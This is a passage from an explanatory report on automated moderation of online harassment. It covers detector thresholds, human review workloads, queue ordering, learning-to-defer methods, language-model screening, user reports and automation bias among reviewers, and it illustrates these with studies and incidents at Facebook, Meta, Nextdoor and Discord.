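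A comment that scores just above a threshold is much like one just below it, but Facebook usually treats them differently. The researchers used this to imitate a randomised experiment, comparing what happened after comments on either side of each threshold. They used a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, which allowed for user reports and other systems sometimes overriding the score.

| Group | Outcome | Average just below the deletion threshold | Change due to deletion (95% interval) |
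|---|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders, next 7 days | Comments hidden or deleted | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| First-time offenders, next 7 days | Comments and posts written | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | Later comments hidden or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | Later comments written | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |

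Among first-time offenders, deletion roughly halved the number of further comments that Facebook hid or deleted in the following week, partly because they wrote about a third less. Over 28 days, the effect on how much they wrote was no longer statistically significant, but the effect on rule-breaking persisted. Repeat offenders also broke the rules less often, with 0.28 fewer hidden or deleted comments over 28 days, though this estimate is less precise. In short threads, people other than the original author also wrote fewer comments that broke the rules. Deletion had no significant effect in longer threads, and hiding comments had no significant effect anywhere.

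The study probably understates the effect of deletion, because the comparison comments just below the threshold were usually hidden already. It also measured rule-breaking by what Facebook's systems caught, so users who learned to phrase their threats less obviously would appear to have stopped breaking the rules. The drop in writing is worrying because Facebook was least sure about deleting comments just above the threshold, so some of the people who wrote a third less that week may have done nothing wrong.

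Two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, also found that hiding content did not lead people to visit more, write more or post a smaller amount of offensive material. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes the trials, each of which had 100,000 users. The first hid comments only after somebody had reported them, which reduced views of offensive comments by 12%. The second hid anything that scored at least 0.70 on Perspective as soon as it appeared, which reduced views of offensive posts by 95%.

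Grüning and Katsaros suggest that deletion worked on Facebook because it came with a notice, whereas people whose comments are hidden don't know that anything happened. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested a notice on its own. The result of the second Nextdoor trial also has a simpler explanation. The average user in its comparison group saw fewer than 0.1 offensive posts in 60 days, so removing nearly all of them could hardly change how people behave. Hiding a message still spares its target, and if the sender did nothing wrong, it is good that hiding doesn't change their behaviour. But a service that hopes to change a harasser's behaviour should probably tell them what they did wrong.

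### Meta's change of January 2025

Meta limited its filters mostly to severe violations, began waiting for reports of less severe ones, and raised its thresholds. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the change a trade-off and said that "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. It then audited its automated systems and, while it worked on the ones that made too many mistakes, switched them off. It also sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Mistakes in the United States halved by the end of March 2025. In its next quarterly report, Meta said it had cut them by more than 75% on a weekly basis.

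The digital rights organisation SMEX called the first of these improvements a by-product of doing less. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* supports this view, reporting that removals in some categories fell by as much as 50% in early 2025. The later cut in mistakes of more than 75% suggests that precision improved too, unless American removals fell just as steeply. Far fewer people lost posts that broke no rule, which is a benefit even if Meta achieved it by removing less.

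The effect on abuse is harder to determine. Meta attributed the small rise in harassment on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025 to a spike in March. The rise in violent and graphic content was larger:

| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
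| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers labelled the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Meta also attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its work on reducing mistakes. The published share is now about three times what it was before the change, but changes in labelling explain part of the increase, and Meta doesn't say how much each cause contributed. Its account is still good evidence that looser enforcement let more violent material through and that adjusting the detectors removed some of it again. The evidence on harassment is too weak to conclude much either way.

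Waiting for reports causes harm that prevalence doesn't measure, because somebody has to read a cruel message before they can report it, and that person is often its target. Meta made an exception for teenagers and still hides bullying from them proactively. This is a sensible use of separate thresholds, because a score that doesn't justify deleting a post for everybody may well justify hiding it from a 14-year-old.

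### Discord's accidental bans

Discord designed its image-matching system to pause a user's uploads while a member of staff checked the image. From May 2026, a bug turned these pauses into bans and stopped the system from lifting them after staff had cleared the users, so each ban "just stayed in place", according to the statement quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026).

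The images included chessboards, game textures and, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026), spreadsheets. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a user who reported a permanent suspension for child sexual abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot. The problem got the company's attention only after the system, which had already affected about 8,200 accounts, banned another 200 over one weekend in early July. Discord's co-founder and chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, apologised and said that everyone affected had been unbanned. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that users disputed this in a note attached to the company's announcement on X.

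The 8,400 bans affected roughly 1 in 24,000 of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, a rate so low that a team watching only its overall rate of wrongful bans might have missed the problem. The team needed a daily count of accounts that staff had cleared but that were still restricted. That count should be close to zero, and at Discord it would have grown into the thousands.

The bug did so much damage because a threshold that suits a pause is far too low for a ban. With the hypothetical figures above, it is reasonable to delay someone's posts at a score of 0.4, but banning users at that score would ban six innocent people for every four guilty ones. Discord can safely match images loosely only as long as the consequence is mild. A designer can keep it mild by giving the matching system no power to ban, so that a ban requires a separate instruction from a member of staff.

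Provisional measures also need a time limit. Discord's restriction continued until the software lifted it, so when that step failed, innocent users stayed banned for up to two months. If the restriction had expired after two days unless a reviewer renewed it, the same failure would have kept them banned for only two days. But a time limit also lets a real offender upload again whenever reviewers fall behind. That risk may be unacceptable for suspected child abuse material, in which case the service should keep the restriction when the limit passes and alert a senior member of staff. For a suspected insult, it should let the user post again.

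The notice to the user should also be provisional. Someone whose uploads are paused needs to know that a person will check the flagged image, and roughly when. An accusation of sharing child abuse material can wait until a person has looked at the image and confirmed that it shows abuse.

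## Sending flagged cases to human reviewers

The detector in the running example flags 10,940 accounts, of which only 950 belong to harassers. If a person checks each flagged account before the service suspends it, the service avoids most of the wrong suspensions, but not all, because reviewers also make mistakes.

### What a reviewer adds to the calculation

Suppose a reviewer checks every flagged account, confirms 95% of the real harassers and wrongly confirms 5% of the innocent users.

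- Of the 950 harassers, the reviewer confirms about 902 and clears the other 48.
- Of the 9,990 innocent users, the reviewer clears about 9,490 and wrongly confirms about 500.
- The service therefore suspends about 1,402 people, of whom 902 are harassers, so precision is 64%.

Review prevents about 9,490 wrong suspensions, but more than a third of the people the service suspends are still innocent. The cause is again the base rate, because innocent users in the review queue outnumber harassers by 9,990 to 950, or about 10.5 to 1. Multiplying the odds of 950 to 9,990 that a queued user is a harasser by the reviewer's likelihood ratio of 19 (95 ÷ 5) gives about 1.8 harassers suspended for every innocent user.

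The same reviewer would get far better results with the stricter detector, which flags the same 950 harassers but only 106 innocent users. The service would then suspend about 902 harassers and 5 innocent people, a precision of 99%. A designer unhappy with the results of review should therefore examine the detector before blaming the reviewers.

A service that must keep the looser detector can ask a second reviewer to check every account the first one confirmed, and suspend the user only if both agree. It could also have two people review every case and let a third decide when they disagree. This table assumes that all reviewers have the same error rates, that their errors are independent, and that each review takes three minutes.

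| Who decides | Correct suspensions | Wrong suspensions | Precision | Overall recall | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector alone | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 95% | 0 |
| One reviewer | 902 | 500 | 64% | 90% | 547 |
| Two reviewers who must agree | 857 | 25 | 97% | 86% | 617 |
| A majority of three | 943 | 72 | 93% | 94% | 1,146 |

Requiring a second reviewer to agree prevents 95% of the remaining wrong suspensions and adds only 70 hours of work, because the second reviewer reads 1,402 cases instead of 10,940. It also leaves another 45 harassers unsuspended. Requiring a majority of three reviewers instead still suspends most of those harassers, but takes nearly twice as long.

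The gain from a second reviewer disappears if both reviewers make the same mistakes. They then confirm the same 902 harassers and the same 500 innocent users, so precision stays at 64% despite the extra 70 hours of review. In practice, their mistakes probably overlap only in part. Suppose half of the 500 innocent users write in a way that misleads every reviewer, and the other half were confirmed through carelessness. A second reviewer would catch nearly all the careless mistakes and none of the others. About 256 innocent people would lose their accounts, and precision would be 77%.

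A second review is more useful when the second reviewer hasn't seen the first decision and knows something the first reviewer didn't, such as the dialect or the earlier messages.

### The workload

At three minutes a case, the 10,940 flags take 547 hours to review. About 500 of those hours are spent on innocent people, and the total comes to 36 minutes of review for each harasser the service suspends. Three minutes is optimistic for harassment, because a reviewer may have to read months of messages between two people. At ten minutes a case, the flags would take more than 1,800 hours.

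Suppose the detector produces 10,940 flags every month, and the service employs three reviewers who together work 480 hours a month and can review 9,600 cases in that time. The backlog then grows by 1,340 cases a month. If the team reviews cases in order of arrival, a new case waits 25 days after six months and about seven weeks after a year, and a death threat waits as long as a harmless post flagged by mistake. Facebook listed review time as one of four reasons people see harmful content on its site.

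When a backlog grows, raising the detector's threshold is usually better than shortening each review, because it removes the cases that are least likely to be abusive. If reviewers spent two minutes on a case instead of three, the team could keep up. But if the hurry raised the share of innocent users they wrongly confirm from 5% to 10%, precision would fall from 64% to 47%.

No large service can hire enough people to read everything. In the second quarter of 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion posts a month, or about 4 million posts per reviewer, according to figures that Lykouris and Weng cite in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024).

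### Which case to review first

When reviewers can't reach every case quickly, the order of the queue determines who gets help first. The simplest method, reviewing the highest scores first, finds the most abuse per hour. In the Nigerian study, the top 1% of tweets contained 60% of the hate speech. A second method starts with the most uncertain cases, which are those with scores near 0.5 if the scores are calibrated.

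A third method ranks cases by expected harm. Facebook (2018) described the impact of harmful content as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view, and admitted that the impact of each view is much harder to estimate. Meta now also considers how likely the content is to break the rules.

The three methods would order four invented cases as follows. Expected harm is the score multiplied by the harm abuse would do in an hour, divided by the minutes a review takes.

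| Case | Score | Harm per hour if abusive | Minutes to review | Place by score | Place by uncertainty | Place by expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude insult with few readers | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1 | 1st | 4th | 3rd |
| Insult in a post that is spreading fast | 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| Possible joke between friends | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 3rd | 1st | 4th |
| Possible death threat in a private message | 0.1 | 60 | 5 | 4th | 3rd | 1st |

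Only the ranking by expected harm puts the possible death threat first. If its designer measured harm mainly by views, even this ranking would probably put the threat last, because only one person reads a private message. Views are a poor measure of how harmful harassment is, since it can do its worst damage to a single target.

The ranking should also account for the harm that waiting does to innocent users whose accounts the service has paused. The possible joke between friends should then rank higher, since its author has an even chance of being innocent. Meta also keeps a queue for possible false positives, which it ranks partly by the probability of a mistake and predicted reach. It reviews these cases only when it has capacity, so a person with few followers could wait a long time. A maximum waiting time would keep low-ranked cases from waiting indefinitely.

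Before ranking flagged cases, Meta sends them to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, according to its *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). This should reduce mistakes, but it also divides one queue into many, so cases in one language can wait a long time while reviewers in another have little to do.

### Highest score or greatest uncertainty

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues compared the first two orders in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). They trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussion comments, about 10% of which were toxic. They tested the classifiers on more Wikipedia comments and on a million comments from about 50 news sites, where about 2.5% were toxic.

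In each test, the model sent a fixed share of the comments, from 0.1% to 20%, to a simulated moderator who was always right, and decided the rest alone. In one set of runs it sent the comments with the highest toxicity scores, and in the other those with the highest uncertainty. Uncertainty was calculated as p × (1 − p), where p is the toxicity score, so it is largest at a score of 0.5 and falls towards zero as the score approaches 0 or 1.

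The researchers measured review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments on which the model would otherwise have been wrong. It has a simple relation to the accuracy of the whole system:

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + (share reviewed × review efficiency)

If a model classifies 96% of comments correctly, it gets 4% of them wrong. If a moderator then reviews 5% of all comments, 40% of which the model got wrong, and corrects all of those errors, combined accuracy rises to 98% (0.96 + 0.05 × 0.4).

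Reviewing uncertain comments first raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. It also raised the combined system's ROC AUC by about 0.01 and its area under the precision-recall curve by about 0.05. These gains held for all the models and shares of comments reviewed that were tested. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the review order helped more than any improvement to the model, including averaging ten copies of it.

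When moderators reviewed a large share of the comments, review efficiency was higher if they started with the comments scored most toxic rather than those the model was most uncertain about. On the news sites, this happened at a smaller share. Kivlichan and colleagues think this is because these models wrongly flag harmless comments more often than they miss toxic ones, so a moderator who reads enough high-scoring comments will find many mistakes. Even then, the combined system had a better ROC AUC when moderators started with the most uncertain comments.

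Reviewing uncertain cases first isn't best for every service. The experiment assumes that the model acts alone on everything the moderator doesn't read. There, reviewing 100 accounts that score 0.99 would prevent about one wrong suspension, while reviewing 100 that score 0.5 would correct about 50 mistakes. But if the service suspends nobody without a reviewer's approval, reviewers would catch about 99 harassers in the first group and only 50 in the second. Reviewing the highest scores first is then better, at least when all the abuse is equally harmful. For services that require a moderator's approval, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest reviewing a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain cases.

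Assuming a perfect moderator also favours the uncertainty order, because messages that confuse a model often confuse people too. The researchers did not test their methods with real moderators.

### When the queue is long

The three score zones from the previous section have fixed limits, but the numbers of cases and reviewers change from hour to hour. As a result, the queue overflows when many cases arrive, and during quiet periods reviewers could handle more cases than the system sends them.

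Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that sends a case to review only if the expected harm of leaving the decision to the machine, multiplied by a fixed weight, is at least the number of similar cases already waiting. With a weight of 10, an account with an expected harm of 4 joins the queue if no more than 40 similar cases are waiting, while an account with an expected harm of 1 joins only if no more than 10 are waiting. The review band therefore narrows as the queue grows.

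The researchers simulated a service where the number of reviewers repeatedly dropped from nine to two. Their rule did almost as well as an ideal plan with the same staff. Rules that ignored the queue did much worse, even one that adjusted to the expected number of posts and reviewers, and the gap widened the longer posts stayed visible. The simulation had only two kinds of post and assumed reviewers were always right, so it is better evidence for watching the queue than for this exact formula.

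The classifier learns from reviewers' decisions, but reviewers see only the posts the system sends them. In a second simulation, one kind of post was harmful 95% of the time. A rule based only on the immediate benefit of each review never sent any of these posts to a person, because another kind always had the longer queue, so the classifier never learned that they were harmful. Lykouris and Weng solved this by reserving one place in the queue for a post chosen to help the classifier learn. A real service could reserve a small part of its reviewers' time for the same purpose.

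### Rules for when to trust the model

Moderators often know where a detector goes wrong before anyone has measured its errors. With conditional delegation, they write rules for when to trust the detector. For example, a rule might be to act on the detector's flags when a comment contains a particular slur and to send other flagged comments to a human reviewer.

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested whether people can write such rules. They recruited 240 online workers, who were not professional moderators, and analysed the results of 234. Each person searched a collection of comments for words and chose at least ten as rules. Half the participants worked with Wikipedia comments, which were similar to the model's training data, and half with Reddit comments, which were not.

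One group of participants saw only the model's decision on each comment. A second group also saw the words behind that decision, and a third saw all of this plus a list of the words the model relied on most. A fourth group wrote traditional rules without a model, which treated every comment containing a chosen word as toxic. Many Reddit moderators already use rules of this kind through a tool called AutoModerator. Participants earned a bonus for toxic comments their rules reported and lost part of it for harmless ones.

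| | Wikipedia comments | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Rules plus model, compared with the model alone | More precise | More precise |
| Rules plus model, compared with word rules alone | More precise | No better, and worse for people who saw the list of words |

On Wikipedia, a rule could use a word as ordinary as "you" because the model was good at telling personal attacks from harmless mentions. Without the model, banning "you" would be useless. The model was much weaker on Reddit, where it produced about two false positives for every three correct flags even at a threshold of 0.93. The list of words also misled people there by encouraging them to choose a common swear word that users often write without insulting anybody.

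These experiments show that people's rules can make a fairly good model more precise but don't make up for a bad one. The main measure of success was precision, and comments outside the rules got no action. A service that follows this approach has to review those comments or accept missing more abuse. It should also test each rule on a sample of real cases, since the participants felt fairly confident in their rules on both sites.

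Lai and colleagues also tried a version of their model on a subreddit, one of Reddit's volunteer-run forums, where it reported comments to the moderators. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments. A tool that mostly reports innocent people can be worse than no tool for volunteers with limited time.

### Training a model to hand over cases

Developers can also train a model on past decisions to select which cases to send to a person. This method, called learning to defer, uses the reviewer's accuracy on each kind of case as well as the model's confidence, while a fixed review band uses only the model's confidence.

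Suppose a model assigns a message a 0.7 probability of being abusive. If reviewers judge 95% of similar messages correctly, the message should go to a reviewer. If it is in a dialect that reviewers understand poorly, and they judge only 60% of such messages correctly, the model's decision is more likely to be right. A fixed rule that sends every message scored between 0.2 and 0.95 to review would send both.

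Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a method for training such a model:

1. Collect past cases with the correct label and the reviewer's decision on each.
2. Give the classifier one output for each label, such as "abusive" and "harmless", and an extra output for "hand over". The outputs are positive and add up to 1.
3. For each case, calculate a penalty, called the loss, and adjust the model to make the total as small as possible.
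4. In use, hand a case over if the extra output is at least as large as every other output.

The loss for one case is:

loss = −log(output for the correct label) − c × log(output for "hand over")

Here c is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 if not. The first part rewards the model for choosing the correct label, and the second rewards it for handing over only the cases that the reviewer gets right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the best possible division of work, in which the model hands over a case exactly when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess.

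This version treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it could let the model suspend someone who has a 30% chance of being innocent. Mozannar and Sontag also give a general version that weights each kind of mistake separately, which a moderation service would need.

One study tested a method for deciding whether a classifier or a human reviewer should judge each case, using 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The reviewers were simulated, and in one test they made more mistakes on tweets in African-American English. With these reviewers, the combined system was right about 92.9% of the tweets, compared with 89.5% for the classifier alone. This was only slightly better than the 92.4% achieved by a simpler method, which uses separate models to estimate how reliable the classifier and the reviewer are, then picks whichever is more reliable. The first method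 had a larger advantage in a test on images with little training data, where it was right 70% of the time and the simpler method 62%.

The classifier's false positive rate was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The researchers then added simulated reviewers who were equally accurate on both groups and had a gap of only 3 points. With the simpler method, the whole system's gap rose to 45 points. Mozannar and Sontag found that their own method did not reduce such gaps significantly. Fair reviewers don't guarantee a fair system, because its fairness also depends on which cases reach them. Designers need to measure each group's false positive rate both before and after review.

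Learning to defer requires reviewers' decisions on many cases, and those decisions go out of date when staff or rules change. Newer work addresses some of these problems. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) handles experts who vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that handles missing decisions and controls how the work is divided. For a small service, a measured review band is still much easier to build and explain.

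### A language model between the detector and the reviewer

A language model can screen the 10,940 flagged cases before any person reads them. Suppose it sends the reviewer 95% of the harassers and 10% of the innocent users. The reviewer then has about 1,900 cases to read, which takes 95 hours instead of 547. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's, the service suspends 857 harassers and 50 innocent people, a precision of 94%.

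The language model is more certain to save time than to improve precision. It may clear only the obviously innocent users, whom the reviewer would have cleared anyway. If it fails to clear the 500 innocent users whom the reviewer would mistake for harassers, all of them lose their accounts, and precision is 63%. The model also wrongly clears 48 harassers, so somebody should regularly check a sample of the cases it clears.

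The evidence is mixed on whether language models or people judge content better. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), which tested models on content that advertisers might want to avoid, found that people were more accurate, particularly in complex cases. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that its newer systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's result is newer, but it covers solicitation, which is probably easier to recognise from a single message than harassment is.

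The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends separating easy cases from hard ones and reserving human reviewers for those that need judgment. This requires predicting when the language model is likely to be wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, much simpler model to do this.

In this system, the language model can answer that content breaks the rule, that it doesn't, that the evidence is insufficient, or that the rule is unclear. A second model uses this answer, the probabilities behind it and the language model's stated confidence to estimate the chance that the answer is right. If that chance is too low, the system sends the case to a person. Cases with insufficient evidence go to senior reviewers, and unclear rules go back to the people who write them.

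The researchers compared this system with the best of three simpler measures of uncertainty on a set of English texts. With GPT-4o mini as the language model, the system sent 148 cases to people, less than half the 331 sent by the simpler measure. The published costs imply that both methods caught roughly 100 of the language model's 150 errors. On a set of videos, the system helped some language models but made little difference to the cost for others, such as Qwen3 14B. Asking the language model to reason step by step made it more confident without making its confidence more accurate.

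Bachar and colleagues also report that the total cost fell to $38, from $127 without review. This overstates the saving, because their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. Counting it once gives a cost of about $120. They assumed that a review costs 64% as much as an uncaught error, so review saves money only if more than 64% of the cases sent to people are errors, and about two-thirds were in this study. Review would be worthwhile far more often for a service where a wrong suspension costs 20 times as much as a review. The language models in the study are much weaker than today's best.

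A system like this can work on a large scale. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, tuned classifiers to catch 99% of rule-breaking Reddit comments and then had people check a sample of the flags. They estimated that forum moderators had removed only about one in ten violations in late 2020. But they were only measuring abuse, so no user had to wait for their decision.

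### User reports as a second signal

A user's report can add evidence, much like a flag from a second detector. Suppose that users report 40% of harassers and 1% of innocent people in a given month, and that reports are independent of the detector's flags. A report then has a likelihood ratio of 40. Of the 10,940 flagged accounts, users would also have reported about 380 harassers and 100 innocent people, so precision among accounts both flagged and reported is 79% before anyone reviews them.

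A reviewer could check these 480 accounts in 24 hours. With the same error rates as before, the service would suspend 361 harassers and 5 innocent people. But the other 570 flagged harassers are among the accounts nobody reported, and only about one in 18 of those accounts belongs to a harasser. Some targets don't report because they are afraid or have given up, so a service shouldn't treat the lack of a report as proof that an account is innocent.

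Reports are less useful if users tend to report the same harmless messages that the detector flags. If users reported 10% of the flagged innocent people instead of 1%, about 1,000 innocent people and 380 harassers would be both flagged and reported, and precision would be 28%.

Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) states that the company's detection was often more accurate than users' reports. By 2025 Meta was relying more on reports before it acted on less severe violations. These positions are compatible because reports that are less accurate than the detector can still improve its precision, provided that the two are wrong about different people.

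Coordinated false reports exploit a system that treats every report as independent. An ordinary user has a 0.1% chance of being a harasser. If each report multiplies the odds by 40, one report raises the chance to 4%, two raise it to 62% and three to 98%. One person with three accounts could therefore make an innocent user look almost certainly guilty.

Requiring a flag from the detector as well as a report is only a partial defence. Attackers can choose victims whose writing the detector already wrongly flags, such as people who use reclaimed slurs, and report them. They can also flood the queue with false reports. At three minutes each, 10,000 would take 500 hours to review, about as long as all the flags in the running example.

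A service can limit the damage by counting reports from linked accounts, or from a sudden burst, as a single piece of evidence. It can also give more weight to people whose earlier reports were correct. But someone reporting for the first time has no record, and a harasser who attacks many people may also cause a burst of reports. It is therefore safest for the service to use reports to move a case up the queue and show the reviewer the messages people complained about, but not to suspend an account on reports alone, however many there are.

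## Helping reviewers disagree with the machine

A reviewer can prevent a wrong suspension only by disagreeing with the detector. In the running example, the reviewer clears about 87% of the 10,940 flagged accounts. Suppose the reviewer gets tired, approves one flag in ten without reading it, and judges the rest as carefully as before. The service would then wrongly suspend about 1,450 people instead of 500, and precision would fall from 64% to 39%.

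### Why people accept a machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that resembles moderation. The 450 participants, ordinary people living in Germany, read a simulated feed of ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and chose the law that each illegal post broke. One group saw a single law suggested by an AI assistant, with a short reason. Another saw arguments for and against several laws, and the rest had no help. The researchers made the assistant right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

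When the assistant was wrong, 46% of the people who saw a single suggestion chose the correct law, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments for and against. When it was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Plausible mistakes misled people the most, while suggestions unrelated to the post were easier to notice. The experiment can't show how often a reviewer would clear an innocent user, because the researchers excluded participants who reported harmless posts.

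People also accept suggestions because rejecting them takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer. They missed more errors as a result, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. People who liked AI let more errors through than sceptics did, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference.

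Participants caught 82% of errors such as mistyped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules to spot. A detector that mistakes a reclaimed slur for an attack makes this second kind of error, so reviewers may well miss it.

Trained moderators may do better than these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing their usual kind of work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. But a moderator with a daily quota has the same reason to hurry as an online worker paid by the task.

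### Anchoring and time pressure

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested how anchoring depends on what the screen shows. Online workers checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences with various kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. These results are for the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about.

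| What the workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 64% (no significant change) |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing people a verdict and a confidence score without evidence also made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. A moderation screen that puts "abusive, 0.93" next to a message presents its verdict in much the same way.

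Experience also affected how useful the help was. After practice, the workers' unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75% to 83%. On the hardest sentences, evidence no longer helped them, and a screen with the verdict, reasoning and confidence score made them less accurate overall. A service should therefore test its review screen on its own staff and repeat the test as they gain experience.

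People need time to move away from an anchor. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that anchoring gets worse when people have less time to decide. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes time as a resource people need to correct a wrong first impression. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) predicts that hurried people will stop adjusting too early.

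When the assistant was right in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, people took a median of 236 seconds with arguments for and against, compared with 204 seconds with a single suggestion. An extra 32 seconds on each of the 10,940 flags would add 97 hours of review. A manager with a backlog will be tempted to save those hours, but reviewers may need them to catch the detector's mistakes.

### Missing context and unfamiliar language

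Reviewers can also agree with a wrong flag because they are shown only the flagged message, without the conversation around it. *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?* (Pavlopoulos et al., 2020) compared the labels people gave Wikipedia comments with and without the earlier conversation. In one experiment, about 5% of the comments received the opposite label when people lacked the context. The share could be higher for harassment, where the evidence may be spread across many messages.

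*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* describes a similar problem. Google researchers examined a sample of 100 harassment cases in which a language model and a human moderator had disagreed. They sided with the person in 47 and the model in 43, and couldn't settle the other 10 without more context. For violent extremism, 16 of 100 disagreements lacked the necessary context. The model is now old, but a newer one would lack the same information.

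A reviewer who doesn't know a dialect can misread a message even with the whole conversation on screen. The 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which linked detectors' racial bias to their labellers, also found that labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet in African-American English offensive when they were told its dialect. A dialect label is easy to add to the screen, but it can't replace a reviewer who speaks the dialect.

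More context can introduce other biases, for instance if reviewers can see that one person in a dispute is much more prominent. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and businesses. Without suggestions, participants showed five biases towards the more powerful side. Suggestions labelled as coming from an AI reduced most of these biases but strengthened one and introduced another. The suggestions were based on the judgments of real moderators, so the experiment shows how people respond to good advice they believe comes from an AI.

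### Missing abuse because it is rare

Reviewers who see very little abuse can make the opposite mistake and clear people who are guilty. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

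Rubber-stamping the detector's flags leads to wrong suspensions, whereas the low-prevalence effect leads reviewers to miss abuse because they have learned not to expect it. If the reviewer in the running example missed 30% of the harassers instead of 5%, the service would suspend 665 of them instead of 902. A 30% miss rate is probably too pessimistic, because almost 9% of that queue is abusive and reading messages is different from searching images. The risk of misses is greater for people who audit unflagged accounts, of which only 1 in 20,000 may belong to a harasser. If they miss any harassers in their sample, the service will overestimate its detector's recall.

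The same service can suffer from both problems. A reviewer may approve flags with high scores too easily and dismiss the rest too quickly.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong, so the policies legitimise faulty algorithms by letting officials point to a human safeguard that doesn't work. If something goes wrong, the person who approved the decision may also take the blame for a system that others chose.

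The running example shows how this could happen in moderation. The service suspends 500 innocent people and 902 harassers with the looser detector and one reviewer, but 106 innocent people and 950 harassers with the stricter detector and no reviewer. A company that defends the looser detector by saying that a person checks every flag would be using human review to justify the worse system.

One reply is that this is an argument against bad detectors, and that review still helps when the detector is good, as it does with the stricter one. Another is that reviewers can get better at correcting a machine, as they did when Jain and colleagues changed what people saw. A large platform also can't stop using algorithms, as a welfare office perhaps could, because it has too many posts for people to read.

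These replies are good, but they don't justify a requirement that merely puts a person in the process. Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that people can oversee it, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. A platform could provide such evidence by publishing how often its reviewers correct the detector's known mistakes. Reviewers also need the power to reverse those mistakes. Discord's staff cleared users correctly, but a bug kept those users banned.

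### A review procedure

The following procedure tries to get a separate judgment from the reviewer. Much of the evidence for it comes from other kinds of work.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a first judgment | Tested, but on other tasks |
| Show the conversation and the account's history | Tested for conversations; only reasoned for account history |
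| Require the reviewer to name the rule and the evidence | Only reasoned |
| Mix in cases with known answers | A related method tested in image searches |
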